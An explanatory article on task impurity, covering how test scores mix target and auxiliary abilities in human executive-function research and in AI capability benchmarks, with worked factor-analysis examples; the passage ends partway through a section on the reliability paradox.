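# Task impurity in AI capability benchmarks, and how designers try to isolate a single ability

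## What task impurity is and why no task avoids it

Task impurity means that a test score reflects every ability the test draws on, not only the one it is named after. The term comes from psychologists who study executive functions, the abilities that control other mental processes, such as holding back a habitual response or switching between tasks. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence, where developers publish scores for "reasoning", "planning" or "memory" from tasks that also require many other abilities.

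The 2-back task, a common laboratory test of working memory (the short-term holding and handling of information), also requires many other abilities. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant presses one key if the current letter matches the one two positions earlier and another key if it does not. If the letters so far are t, d and m, and the next is d, the right answer is "yes". To give it, the participant must have understood the instruction and still remember it, see the new letter and recognise it as a d, remember the earlier d and the m in the right order, compare the new letter with the earlier d while ignoring the m, and find the correct key before the next letter appears. Between trials, the participant must also drop the oldest letter from memory and add the newest.

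In *Comparison of the Working Memory Load in N-Back and Working Memory Span*, Scharinger, Soutschek and colleagues (2017) explain that a 1-back task only requires participants to keep replacing the remembered item. A 2-back task also requires them to shift attention between remembered items, suppress the ones they no longer need, and resist answering "yes" to a match in the wrong position. A slip at any of these points produces the same wrong key press. Psychologists have not settled what the task measures. According to *Exploring the n-back task*, a review by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), some studies treat it as a test of updating, others as a test of storage capacity or attentional control.

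### Terms

A construct is an ability or trait, such as working memory or reasoning, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from performance. An item is a single question or trial with a scored answer, such as the d above. A task is a kind of problem, with a rule for what counts as a correct answer. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items, from one or more tasks, that developers use to compare AI systems. The target ability is the one ability a task's designers mean to measure. An auxiliary demand is anything else the task requires for success, such as reading the instructions, seeing the image, or producing the answer in the right format. Construct validity, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it for language model benchmarks, concerns whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Impurity is one of several threats to construct validity.

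Auxiliary demands differ from difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Word problems or pictures change the auxiliary demands even when the sums stay the same, and they can raise or lower the score, since familiar content sometimes helps. Making a test purer therefore does not necessarily make it easier. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish the load of a problem itself from the load of its presentation, and they point out that plain accuracy mixes the two, along with failures to follow instructions.

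### Why content always enters the score

Designers can reduce auxiliary demands but cannot eliminate them. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015) explain in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* that a control ability needs something to operate on. A test of inhibition, for example, must include a particular response to inhibit. In the Stroop task, a standard test of inhibition, participants see a colour word printed in a different colour ("red" in blue ink) and must name the ink colour while suppressing the urge to read the word. Their scores therefore depend on how well they process colour and how fast they articulate, as well as on inhibition.

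Changing the material does not make a task pure, because the new material has demands of its own. A 2-back task that uses dots in a grid instead of letters depends on spatial processing. A version with tones depends on hearing, and Huang and colleagues report that people are generally more accurate but slower on auditory versions than on visual ones. Even small choices of material matter. Scharinger and colleagues used the digits 1 to 9 in their n-back task but left out 7, because its two-syllable name might have loaded verbal memory differently from the rest.

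Language models don't face some of the demands that tests place on humans, such as pressing keys. Hu and Frank describe a method that removes further demands. Instead of asking the model to state the next word of a sentence, the researcher measures the probability it assigns to the correct word. But the model must still handle the sentence's vocabulary and grammar. When researchers compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, the options can also introduce artefacts, for instance because one is a more common expression.

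The argument applies most strictly to control abilities. In a vocabulary test, the words are themselves the target, so the only auxiliary demands are the instructions and the manner of response. The argument also shows only that other processes take part in every item, not how much they contribute to differences between test takers' scores. That depends on who takes the test, so a task that is fairly pure for university students can be very impure for a machine. Adults with good eyesight can all recognise printed letters, so letter recognition doesn't create differences between their scores. If a system that handles images badly takes the same test, letter recognition may determine its whole result.

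### The additive model

Snyder and colleagues divide a score on an executive task into four parts. In simplified form:

score = a × target ability + b × shared ability + c₁ × auxiliary ability 1 + c₂ × auxiliary ability 2 + … + error

In the spatial version of the n-back, participants track positions. The target ability is updating, which means replacing old information with new. The shared ability is whatever updating tasks have in common with other tests of control, which Snyder and colleagues think is mainly the capacity to keep a goal in mind. In a 2000 study of 137 young adults, Miyake and colleagues had found that updating, shifting and inhibition are separable but correlated. The auxiliary abilities include spatial processing. The error term covers random fluctuation, such as a lapse of attention or a lucky guess.

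Each weight is how much the score rises when that ability rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. If all the quantities have the same scale and are uncorrelated, the square of a weight gives the share of the variance in scores that comes from that ability. A poor score on the spatial n-back has at least three possible explanations besides chance: weak updating, weak general control, or weak spatial processing. General control counts as impurity for a researcher studying updating alone, but it is most of the target for one studying executive function as a whole.

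Random errors tend to cancel out over a longer test, but the influence of auxiliary abilities remains because every added item of the same kind makes the same demands. A thousand spatial trials measure the same mixture of abilities as a hundred, only more precisely, so a score can be very reliable and still very impure.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014) write in *A task is a task is a task* that researchers commonly agree no task is process-pure, and they provide figures to support this. They gave nine working memory tasks to 101 younger and 103 older adults and estimated how strongly each task reflected what all nine had in common. Among the younger adults, a 3-back task with digits had a weight of 0.63 on this common working memory factor, which means the factor accounted for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the differences in scores. The task's reliability was 0.92 out of a maximum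 of 1, so random error accounted for less than a tenth. Roughly half of the differences must then have come from things peculiar to n-back tasks or to digits. For reading span, in which participants judge sentences while memorising letters, the same calculation puts the share of working memory at only about 23%. Both are well-established laboratory tests, yet working memory accounts for less than half of the differences in scores on each. The exact numbers would shift with other people and other tasks, and Schmiedek and colleagues call their conclusions about particular kinds of task tentative.

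### When every step must succeed

In the additive model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. That is a reasonable approximation for many human test scores, but it is a poor description of a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. A system that misreads a picture puzzle cannot solve it by reasoning harder about the wrong picture. For such tasks the natural model is a product:

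probability of a correct answer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, two imaginary systems might work on puzzles that require them to perceive a picture correctly and then find the rule behind it.

| System | Perceives correctly | Then finds the rule | Score | Failures that begin in perception | Score if perception were perfect |
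|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 90% | 68.4% | 76% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 72% | 68.4% | 16% | 72% |

The two scores are identical, so nobody can tell from them alone which step failed. A developer should work on vision to improve A and on reasoning to improve B. If the benchmark is named "reasoning", a reader will probably conclude that both systems reason equally well, when A reasons much better.

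Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, found something close to system A in practice. They tested models that process both images and text on puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. When they inspected the models' written reasoning, they found that about 80% of the failures began with a perception error. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so the figure includes puzzles on which the reasoning might also have failed. It is good evidence that perception was usually the first obstacle for those models, but weaker evidence about how well they would have reasoned if they had perceived the puzzles correctly.

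Because the score is a product of success rates, it can never exceed the success rate of the weakest step. A system that perceives half the pictures correctly scores at most 50%, however well it reasons. Errors also accumulate over long chains, so ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a correct answer only about 60% of the time. A weak auxiliary ability makes progress in the target ability look smaller than it is. If both systems become ten percentage points better at finding the rule, B's score rises by 9.5 points and A's by only 7.6.

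Statisticians have a version of each model for single test items, called item response models, which predict success on an item from the test taker's abilities and the item's properties. The "compensatory" version adds the abilities and turns the sum into a probability. The "non-compensatory" version calculates a separate probability for each ability, from the gap between the test taker's level and what the item requires, and multiplies the results. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) describes the difference as whether skills can make up for each other. This is slightly too strong, because even when the probabilities are multiplied, A's better reasoning offsets its worse perception on average, though only below the ceiling set by the weakest step.

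Which version fits is an empirical question. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 1,040 planning problems given to language models from three families. A multiplicative model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than an additive model with two abilities, which was hardly better than a model with one. So for planning at least, weakness in one ability seems to limit how much strength in the other can help.

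### Shortcuts, contamination and narrow sampling

A task is impure when it requires something besides the target ability. Three other faults can also spoil a test, and they need different remedies.

A shortcut lets the test taker succeed without using the target ability. In the n-back experiment by Scharinger and colleagues, a third of the trials were matches, so a participant who always pressed "no" would have been right two thirds of the time. A subtler shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever a letter feels familiar, without keeping track of its position. Designers guard against this with "lures", such as the last d in the sequence t, h, d, d, which repeats a letter from the wrong position. *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?* notes that people are typically slower and less accurate on such trials. Shortcuts cast doubt on successes, whereas impurity in a chain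 of necessary steps mainly casts doubt on failures, because the test taker may have the target ability but lack something else.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test items or their answers. The sceptical essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an audit in which models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions to a public coding benchmark. The problem comes from the model's training, so the same items may still work well for a model that wasn't trained on them. Keeping the items private helps prevent contamination, but making the task purer does not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, accordingly has separate requirements for tasks to isolate each faculty and for test sets to stay out of public view.

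A test samples too narrowly when its items cover only a small part of the ability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that consists entirely of trolley problems, dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Such a test could be fairly pure and free of shortcuts and contamination, yet still measure little of moral reasoning as a whole. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out much of the construct. Reducing impurity can make narrow sampling worse, because the more a designer strips from a task to isolate an ability, the less of that ability the task is likely to cover. Using several tasks that look different on the surface helps with both problems. Snyder and colleagues recommend this against impurity, because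 what such tasks share is a purer measure of the ability than any one of them, and Schmiedek and colleagues argue that a varied set also covers more of the construct than a set of similar tasks.

Names like "reasoning" and "memory" make task impurity easy to forget. They refer to constructs, but a benchmark yields a count of correct answers, and a reader who sees a low count labelled "reasoning" will naturally suppose that the reasoning failed. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a method for rating tasks by the abilities they require, has identified many benchmarks that do not isolate their intended ability. A test of logical reasoning, for instance, may depend heavily on specialised knowledge. Researchers make the same inference about memory when they interpret a language model's poor 2-back score as a limit on its working memory, although the model may have misunderstood the task.

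Clinical psychologists look beyond a patient's overall score, as Burnell, Burden and colleagues point out in *Not a Number*. Two patients may both score 75% on a battery of tests, one because of a memory deficit and the other because of a problem with executive function, and the pattern of scores across the tests tells them apart. *Not a Number* also describes a test of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, in which a simulated agent has to travel to the right place to make its choice. An agent that navigates badly will fail every item, even if it understands that hidden objects still exist.

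## Studies of executive functions in people

### Tests that barely agreed

In the 1990s, psychologists studied executive functions mostly with a few complex tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards by colour, shape or number. They work out the current rule from feedback on whether each choice was right, and the rule changes after a run of correct answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, participants move disks one at a time between three pegs to reach a target arrangement, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists accepted both as tests of executive function because patients with damage to the brain's frontal lobes often do badly on them.

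If both tests measure executive function, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of healthy adults, elderly people, children and brain-damaged patients, and found that this tendency was weak. Correlations between executive tests were usually 0.40 or lower, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and many were too small to distinguish from chance. Some patients failed the card test but managed the Tower, and others did the reverse. Researchers often concluded that people have several separate executive abilities rather than a single one.

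That conclusion was premature, because impure tests would produce the same pattern, a problem Burgess and Phillips had both raised in 1997. Two tests may draw on the same executive ability and still correlate weakly if one also depends heavily on language and the other on spatial skill. In the card test, for example, the typical "frontal" error is to keep sorting by the old rule. But Dunbar and Sussman had shown in 1995 that people also make this error when their short-term store for speech sounds is impaired, apparently because they lose track of the current category.

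Low reliability was another possible cause. A test that gives inconsistent results when repeated can't correlate strongly with anything else, and complex executive tests were often inconsistent, perhaps because people changed strategy between attempts. A second attempt also may not measure the same thing as the first, because executive control seems to matter most when a task is new.

Researchers also disagreed about what the tests measured. They variously described the card test as measuring set shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving or categorisation, and according to Miyake and colleagues, nobody had tested these proposals independently. The weak correlations could therefore have come from separate abilities, noisy tests, varying strategies or impure tasks, and more correlations between the same tests would not have shown which.

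### Nine simple tasks

Miyake and colleagues started from simpler tasks. They chose three abilities they could define fairly precisely: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting a dominant response. They selected three tasks for each ability, and 137 undergraduates at the University of Colorado took all nine.

| Intended ability | Task | What the participant does |
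|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Adds 3 to each number on one list, subtracts 3 on a second, and alternates on a third |
| Shifting | Number–letter | Sees a pair such as 7G and judges either the number (odd or even) or the letter (vowel or consonant), depending on its place on the screen |
| Shifting | Local–global | Sees a large shape made of small shapes and says how many lines the large or the small one has, depending on the colour |
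| Updating | Keep track | Watches 15 words go by and remembers the latest one in each of several categories |
| Updating | Tone monitoring | Keeps separate counts of high, medium and low tones and responds to every fourth one of each |
| Updating | Letter memory | Recalls the last four letters of a list whose length varies |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Resists looking at a flash in order to catch an arrow on the opposite side |
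| Inhibition | Stop-signal | Classifies words as animals or non-animals, but holds back the response on hearing a tone |
| Inhibition | Stroop | Names the ink colour of a conflicting colour word |

The tasks within each group differ as much as possible in everything except the target ability. Among the shifting tasks, plus–minus requires arithmetic and written answers, number–letter requires classifying characters and pressing buttons, and local–global requires seeing shapes and speaking. The scoring also removes the effect of some auxiliary demands. The plus–minus score is the time for the alternating list minus the average time for the other two lists, so slow arithmetic alone does not count against a student.

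The researchers also excluded a colour-blind student who had great difficulty with the Stroop task and two non-native speakers of English who did very badly on the tasks that relied more on language. Their scores would have mainly reflected auxiliary demands (colour vision and proficiency in English) rather than executive functions.

### How confirmatory factor analysis works

Confirmatory factor analysis is a statistical method for estimating abilities that no single task measures cleanly. The researcher first states which tasks should reflect which ability. The model then condenses the additive model into two parts:

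task score = loading × ability + remainder

The ability is a latent variable, or factor, an unobserved quantity that the method estimates from what several tasks share. The loading is the weight of the factor in a particular task. The remainder contains random error and other demands specific to that task.

The method assumes that the remainders are unrelated to one another. Skill at arithmetic may help a student on plus–minus, but if it doesn't help on the other two shifting tasks, it can't make plus–minus scores correlate with scores on those tasks. Any correlation between the tasks must then come from the factor. With standardised scores, the correlation between two tasks for the same ability equals the product of their loadings.

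The correlations that Miyake and colleagues report for the shifting tasks are enough for a rough calculation by hand:

- plus–minus loading × number–letter loading = 0.32
- plus–minus loading × local–global loading = 0.23
- number–letter loading × local–global loading = 0.32

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the plus–minus loading, 0.23, so the loading is about 0.48. The same steps give loadings of 0.67 for number–letter and 0.48 for local–global. Because the squared loading is the share of variance that the factor explains, shifting accounts for about 23% of the variance in plus–minus scores. The other 77% is in the remainder.

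Correlations between tasks from different groups show how closely the abilities themselves are related. The nine correlations between a shifting task and an updating task average only 0.16, but this understates the relationship between the two abilities, because even the shifting tasks correlate with one another at only 0.29 on average, and the updating tasks at 0.25. Dividing 0.16 by the geometric mean of 0.29 and 0.25 gives a correlation of about 0.57 between shifting and updating once other influences on the scores are removed, close to the 0.56 from the full analysis.

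The full analysis fits all nine tasks at once. The model has to reproduce the 36 correlations among them with only nine loadings and three correlations between factors. This leaves 24 degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways the model could fail to match the data. If the researcher has grouped the tasks badly, the predicted correlations will differ from the observed ones.

All nine loadings in this model were significantly above zero. As a check, Miyake and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis, in which the program looks for groups without knowing the intended ones. It recovered much the same three:

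- **Shifting:** plus–minus 0.40, number–letter 0.58, local–global 0.58
- **Updating:** keep track 0.58, letter memory 0.57, tone monitoring 0.22
- **Inhibition:** antisaccade 0.44, Stroop 0.43, stop-signal 0.38

Tone monitoring was the exception, loading more strongly on inhibition (0.35) than on updating, its intended ability. Looking back, the researchers thought participants might need inhibition to reset a count to zero after the fourth tone, when the natural tendency is to go on counting. They repeated the main analyses without the task and reached the same conclusions.

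The stop-signal task was reliable (0.92) but far from a pure measure of inhibition. The inhibition factor explained only about a seventh of the differences in scores (the square of the task's 0.38 loading).

### Unity and diversity

Correlations between individual tasks ranged from −0.05 to 0.34, as weak as in the earlier studies. Correlations between factors were much stronger, at 0.63 for updating and inhibition, 0.56 for shifting and updating, and 0.42 for shifting and inhibition. Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, cite this contrast to explain why researchers turned to latent variables. Much of the disagreement between tests evidently came from the tests rather than the abilities. However, latent variables remove random error and task-specific demands together, so the stronger correlations do not show how much of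 the disagreement each had caused.

Miyake and colleagues tested whether the three abilities were distinct by fitting simpler models and measuring how much worse those models matched the data. Their main measure was chi-square (χ²), which grows as the predicted correlations differ more from the observed ones.

| Model | χ² | Increase over the three-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Three correlated factors | 20.29 | – |
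| Updating and inhibition merged | 24.29 | 4.00 |
| Shifting and inhibition merged | 29.17 | 8.88 |
| Shifting and updating merged | 29.35 | 9.06 |
| One factor for everything | 36.17 | 15.88 |
| Three unrelated factors | 47.03 | 26.74 |

A simpler model always fits at least slightly worse, but all five fit worse by more than chance would produce. The model with three unrelated factors fit worst, which is hard to reconcile with the view, popular in the 1990s, that executive functions are simply separate.

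The evidence against a single ability is weaker. The standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model, which did worse only in comparison with the three-factor model. The evidence for separating updating from inhibition is weaker still. Merging them raised χ² by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed for significance, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96.

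Miyake and colleagues summed up the result as "unity and diversity", a phrase that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber had used in 1972 about patients with frontal injuries. People who are good at one of the three abilities tend to be good at the others (unity), but the tendency is far from perfect (diversity). Based on the squared correlations, each pair of abilities shares about 18% to 40% of its variance.

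Snyder and colleagues complain that clinical studies often draw conclusions about executive function in general from a single task. They also complain that studies often treat planning, decision making and verbal fluency as separate abilities, when these complex tasks probably share a set of component processes.

Miyake and colleagues offered two explanations for what the three abilities share, without choosing between them. The first is that all nine tasks require the participant to keep a goal in mind, such as "name the ink, not the word". The second is that all of them may need some kind of inhibition, since updating involves discarding old information and shifting involves dropping the previous task. Some evidence from patients supports the first explanation. Friedman and Robbins recall that Duncan and colleagues found low correlations among frontal lobe tests in people with head injuries,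 but also a common tendency to disregard a requirement that the patient knew about, which they called goal neglect.

### What the complex tests measure

Miyake and colleagues then added each complex test in turn to their three-factor model, to see which factors were needed to predict its score. The last column of the table below is the square of the weight.

| Test | Score | Factor needed | Weight | Share of differences explained |
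|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Errors from keeping to the old rule | Shifting | 0.38 | 14% |
| Tower of Hanoi | Number of moves | Inhibition | 0.37 | 14% |
| Random number generation | Avoiding habitual sequences such as 1–2–3 | Inhibition | 0.39 | 15% |
| Random number generation | Using all the digits equally often | Updating | 0.33 | 11% |
| Operation span | Words recalled after checking sums | Updating | 0.61 | 37% |
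| Dual tasking | Loss from doing mazes and word generation together | None | – | – |

The card test shows why it helps to consider the factors together. Inhibition had a weight of 0.33 when it was the only predictor. When shifting was added to the model, shifting had a weight of 0.33 and the weight of inhibition fell to 0.10. Inhibition had predicted the score mainly because people who are good at inhibition also tend to be good at shifting, so the first model alone would have made the test look like a better measure of inhibition than it is.

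Psychologists commonly describe the Tower of Hanoi as a planning test. Miyake and colleagues doubted this, because most people don't plan the whole sequence. They make whichever move brings the disks closest to looking like the target. That strategy fails when the correct move looks wrong, such as one that takes a disk away from its final peg, and the player must resist the obvious move. The students' mistakes fitted this account. Moves away from the final peg made up 26% of the moves in the best solutions, but 55% of students' first errors came where such a move was needed. For moves that temporarily blocked the target peg, the figures were 33% and 68%. The researchers add that people who did plan ahead, holding a stack of subgoals in memory, might depend more on updating. The ability the test measures therefore depends on the player's strategy as well as on the puzzle.

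In a random number generation task, students had to say a digit from 1 to 9 at every beep, in as random an order as they could. The task yielded two scores that depended on different abilities, so a researcher who reports one overall randomness score mixes those abilities.

Some theorists had suggested that the operation span test measures shifting, because participants alternate between checking sums and memorising words. A model with both updating and shifting fitted the data better than one with updating alone, but it gave shifting a negative weight, as if people who were worse at shifting remembered more words. No theory predicted this. The researchers attributed it to unexpectedly low correlations in this sample and preferred the model with updating alone.

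No factor predicted dual-task performance. Miyake and colleagues suggest that coordinating two tasks may be a further ability, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from a null result.

The shares in the last column are small. Even the factor that best predicts the card test leaves about 86% of the differences between students' scores unexplained, so a low score on the test is weak evidence that a person is poor at shifting. The researchers therefore advise clinicians to give patients several executive tests. For brain imaging, they similarly recommend scanning people during two or more tasks that share a process and looking for the regions active in all of them.

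### The common-factor model

Friedman and Miyake later rearranged the model to represent unity and diversity directly. In the new version, all nine tasks load on a common executive factor. The updating tasks also load on a separate updating factor, and the shifting tasks on a separate shifting factor. The common factor corresponds to the "shared ability" in the additive model that Snyder and colleagues use.

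*A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* describes how such a model works. The common factor accounts for the correlations among all the tasks, and the specific factors account for whatever correlation remains within each group. The specific factors are independent of the common one, so "updating-specific" means what the updating tasks share beyond general control. It is narrower than "updating" in the 2000 study, which also included some general control.

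Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Miyake Revisited* that in Friedman's later data the inhibition factor correlated almost perfectly with the common factor. Once the model had accounted for the common factor, the antisaccade, stop-signal and Stroop tasks shared nothing further, so there is no third specific factor for inhibition.

People may still have an ability to inhibit responses. One interpretation that Demeyer and colleagues discuss is that the common factor is inhibition, which most control tasks require to some extent. Friedman and Miyake instead interpret the factor as the ability to maintain a goal and process information in line with it. On their view, inhibition tasks depend especially heavily on this ability because a participant who fails to keep the goal in mind will fall back on the habitual response. The correlations fit both interpretations equally well.

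The students in the 2000 study did not show the same pattern. Applying the hand calculation for the shifting tasks to the correlations among the three factors puts updating closest to a common factor (0.92), ahead of inhibition (0.69) and shifting (0.61). The confidence intervals are too wide for these estimates to contradict the later finding, but the estimates don't support it either, so the case for merging inhibition into the common factor depends on the later samples.

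Friedman and Robbins note that the two versions typically fit the data about equally well. The newer one, the common-factor model, is mainly more convenient. If a psychiatric symptom correlates with poor shifting, for example, researchers can't easily tell from the three-factor model whether the cause is weak control in general or a problem specific to shifting. The common-factor model estimates the symptom's link to each separately. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) reviewed the existing studies in *The unity and diversity of executive functions* and found that neither version had held up in every sample.

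### What the method requires

Factor analysis needs at least three tasks to estimate an ability from its own tasks alone. Two tasks provide only one correlation, which is not enough to determine two loadings. Three tasks provide three correlations, which are just enough to determine three loadings but leave none to check the result. The 2000 study used the correlations between tasks in different groups for that check.

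Factor analysis also needs many test takers who differ in the ability. With 137 people, researchers can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.17 from zero, and most of the correlations between tasks in different groups in the 2000 study were below that. Small samples and too few tasks can also produce impossible results. When Demeyer and colleagues fitted the common-factor model to data from 247 students, one task had a standardised loading of 14.72, although their three-factor model gave ordinary loadings of 0.26 to 0.51. Applying factor analysis to AI requires a large and varied set of models in place of the students.

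Finally, the tasks for an ability must not share an auxiliary demand, because the method keeps whatever the tasks have in common, whether that is the target ability or something else. Suppose that three tasks all require switching between two rules and answering by pressing one of two keys. Each score reflects two unrelated skills, shifting and speed at the keys, with a weight of 0.5 each. Any two tasks then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and each receives a loading of 0.71.

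Now suppose that participants press keys in one task, speak in another and write in the third, so that each task has its own auxiliary demand with the same weight of 0.5. The correlations fall to 0.25 and the loadings to 0.50. The factor from this second set reflects only shifting, whereas half the variance of the first set's factor is key-pressing speed. The first set still looks better because its correlations and loadings are higher, and the scores from its three tasks would not reveal the contribution of key-pressing speed.

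The error also distorts correlations with other abilities. If shifting truly correlates with updating at 0.60, and key-pressing speed is unrelated to updating, the contaminated factor will correlate with updating at only 0.42, making the two abilities look more separate than they are.

Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues (2023), in *A true reflection of executive functioning or a representation of task-specific variance?*, argue that many studies after 2000 measured shifting with tasks too similar to isolate it. Researchers often used three tasks that followed an identical procedure and differed only in whether they involved colours and shapes, letters and numbers, or categories of objects. The resulting factor could just as well reflect processing speed or skill at alternating between two keys. When Sambol and colleagues used less similar tasks, they found no shifting factor, though one of these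 tasks, naming words that begin with a given letter, is an unusual measure of shifting.

The criticism applies much less to the original study, where students wrote, pressed buttons and spoke. But all three of its shifting scores were differences in time and all three updating scores measured accuracy, which alone might have separated the two factors. Miyake and colleagues reply that the inhibition group contained both kinds of score and still fitted the model well, and that the factors predicted the complex tests according to ability rather than type of score. They concede that they can't completely rule out some other demand shared by the tests within a group.

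A demand that all nine tasks share would instead end up in the common factor. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* argues that how quickly people take in information is such a demand. If that is right, the "unity" of executive functions is itself a case of task impurity.

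## Later re-analyses that question the human solution

### How often the models hold up

Psychologists turned to factor analysis to recover abilities from impure tasks. If it works, the same abilities should reappear when other researchers test other people. Karr and colleagues checked whether they do. Their review covered 46 samples with 9,756 people in total, and the model that research teams most often accepted depended on the participants' age:

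| Age group | Models accepted most often |
|---|---|
| Preschool children | One or two factors |
| School-age children | Three factors |
| Adolescents and adults | Three factors, or the common-factor model |
| Older adults | Two or three factors |

Some of this variation may be real, since abilities could separate as children grow up. To find out how much each result depended on its sample, Karr and colleagues took the correlations from 21 of the studies, 11 on children or adolescents and 10 on adults. They simulated 5,000 new samples from each study's correlations and fitted seven competing models to each sample. A model passed if it converged, meaning the program reached a proper solution, and met fairly lenient standards of fit.

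No model passed consistently. Among adults, the common-factor model did best, passing in 41–42% of cases on average. Among children and adolescents, a one-factor model did best, at 32–36%. The common-factor model's lead may be small. *Towards a Multivariate Assessment of Executive Functions* (Karr, 2017) reported an earlier version of the analysis, in which the pass rates for adults were 33–34% for that model and 25–32% for the three-factor model.

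These rates don't prove the models wrong, because a correct model can fail by chance in a small sample. But they do make the published record look suspiciously good, since research teams nearly always report a model that fits, even though similar samples would often have failed to support it. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals favour well-fitting models from samples too small to give a repeatable answer.

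A model can also fit well but explain little if the correlations it reproduces are weak. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, combined ten studies of the three-factor model, with 2,478 participants. They estimated that the factors explained 72% of the variance in shifting tasks, 64% in updating tasks and 30% in inhibition tasks. The first two figures may be too high. Rosales and colleagues converted the loadings to another scale (Fisher's z) before averaging them, and if they squared the averages without converting them back, the correct shares are nearer 48%, 44% and 25%, with inhibition still the lowest.

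### The trouble with inhibition

Gärtner and Strobel (2021), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, set out to replicate Friedman and Miyake's earlier finding of two closely related factors in inhibition tasks, one for holding back a habitual response and one for ignoring distractors. They gave 190 adults in Dresden three tasks of each kind. The antisaccade, Stroop and stop-signal tasks required participants to hold back a habitual response. The distractor tasks included the flanker task, in which participants identify a central letter while ignoring the letters on either side.

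Only two of the 15 correlations between tasks were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.29. The two-factor model fitted poorly. Only three tasks loaded significantly on their factors, the factors were not significantly related to each other, and between 77% and 95% of the variance in the tasks remained unexplained. Because some participants may have traded accuracy for speed, the researchers also tried a score that divides average response time by the proportion of correct answers. The fit improved to mediocre, but two of the six tasks still had no significant loading.

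Paap, Anders-Jefferson and colleagues (2020), in *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*, used tasks that looked much more alike. Their 201 students responded to arrows by pressing keys, and each score was an interference score, the extra time a student needed when some irrelevant feature conflicted with the right answer:

- **Simon task:** the arrow's position on the screen conflicts with the side of the correct key.
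- **Vertical Stroop task:** the arrow's position conflicts with its direction, as when an upward arrow appears below the centre.
- **Spatial Stroop task:** the position conflicts with both the direction and the key.
- **Flanker task:** neighbouring arrows point the opposite way from the central one.

The first three tasks formed a cluster, and the flanker task did not correlate with it. An established classification of these conflicts implies instead that the flanker and spatial Stroop tasks should correlate most, because they involve the same two types. In the clustered tasks, the misleading information belongs to the arrow itself, whereas in the flanker task it comes from other arrows. A student can therefore deal with it in the flanker task by narrowing attention to the centre of the screen, without suppressing anything. Paap and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop interpreting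 flanker, Simon and spatial Stroop scores as measures of a general ability to inhibit.

Results like these could mean that people do have a general ability to inhibit, but the tasks are so impure that it barely affects the scores. They could also mean that there is no such ability, and that "inhibition" is a name for several unrelated ways of dealing with conflict. Rey-Mermet and colleagues, who gave people 11 inhibition tasks, lean towards the second explanation. According to Paap and colleagues, Rey-Mermet's group thinks each task measures a highly specific skill at resolving its own kind of interference. In the 11-task study, as in several others, each supposed inhibition factor mostly reflected a single task.

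Gärtner and Strobel mention both readings. Their main argument for the second is that updating and shifting tasks are also impure and weakly correlated, yet other researchers have extracted factors from them. That is suggestive, but the comparison may be biased against inhibition because, as Sambol and colleagues complained, shifting tasks often share a procedure. A shared procedure would produce a factor whether or not the ability exists.

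Correlations alone aren't enough to tell which reading is right, because a trace of a real ability looks much the same as no ability in a sample of 190. Using purer tasks could settle the question, since correlations should rise as impurity falls if the ability exists. But random error can also hide a shared ability, and inhibition scores contain a lot of random error.

### The reliability paradox

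The Stroop effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology. In one large project, every laboratory that tried to reproduce it succeeded. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call the effect reliable because nearly everyone shows it. A researcher who studies differences between people needs a test that ranks them in the same order each time. These requirements conflict because if everyone slows down by about the same amount, the average effect is easy to detect, but the small differences between people are lost in measurement error.

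Hedge and colleagues had students take seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. In their first group, response times in the flanker task had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between the two, which researchers use to measure inhibition, had a reliability of only 0.40. Stroop difference scores were more reliable, at 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups. Some other effects had reliabilities close to zero.

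Subtraction causes much of the loss. When the two scores vary equally between people, the reliability of their difference is:

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, their difference has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

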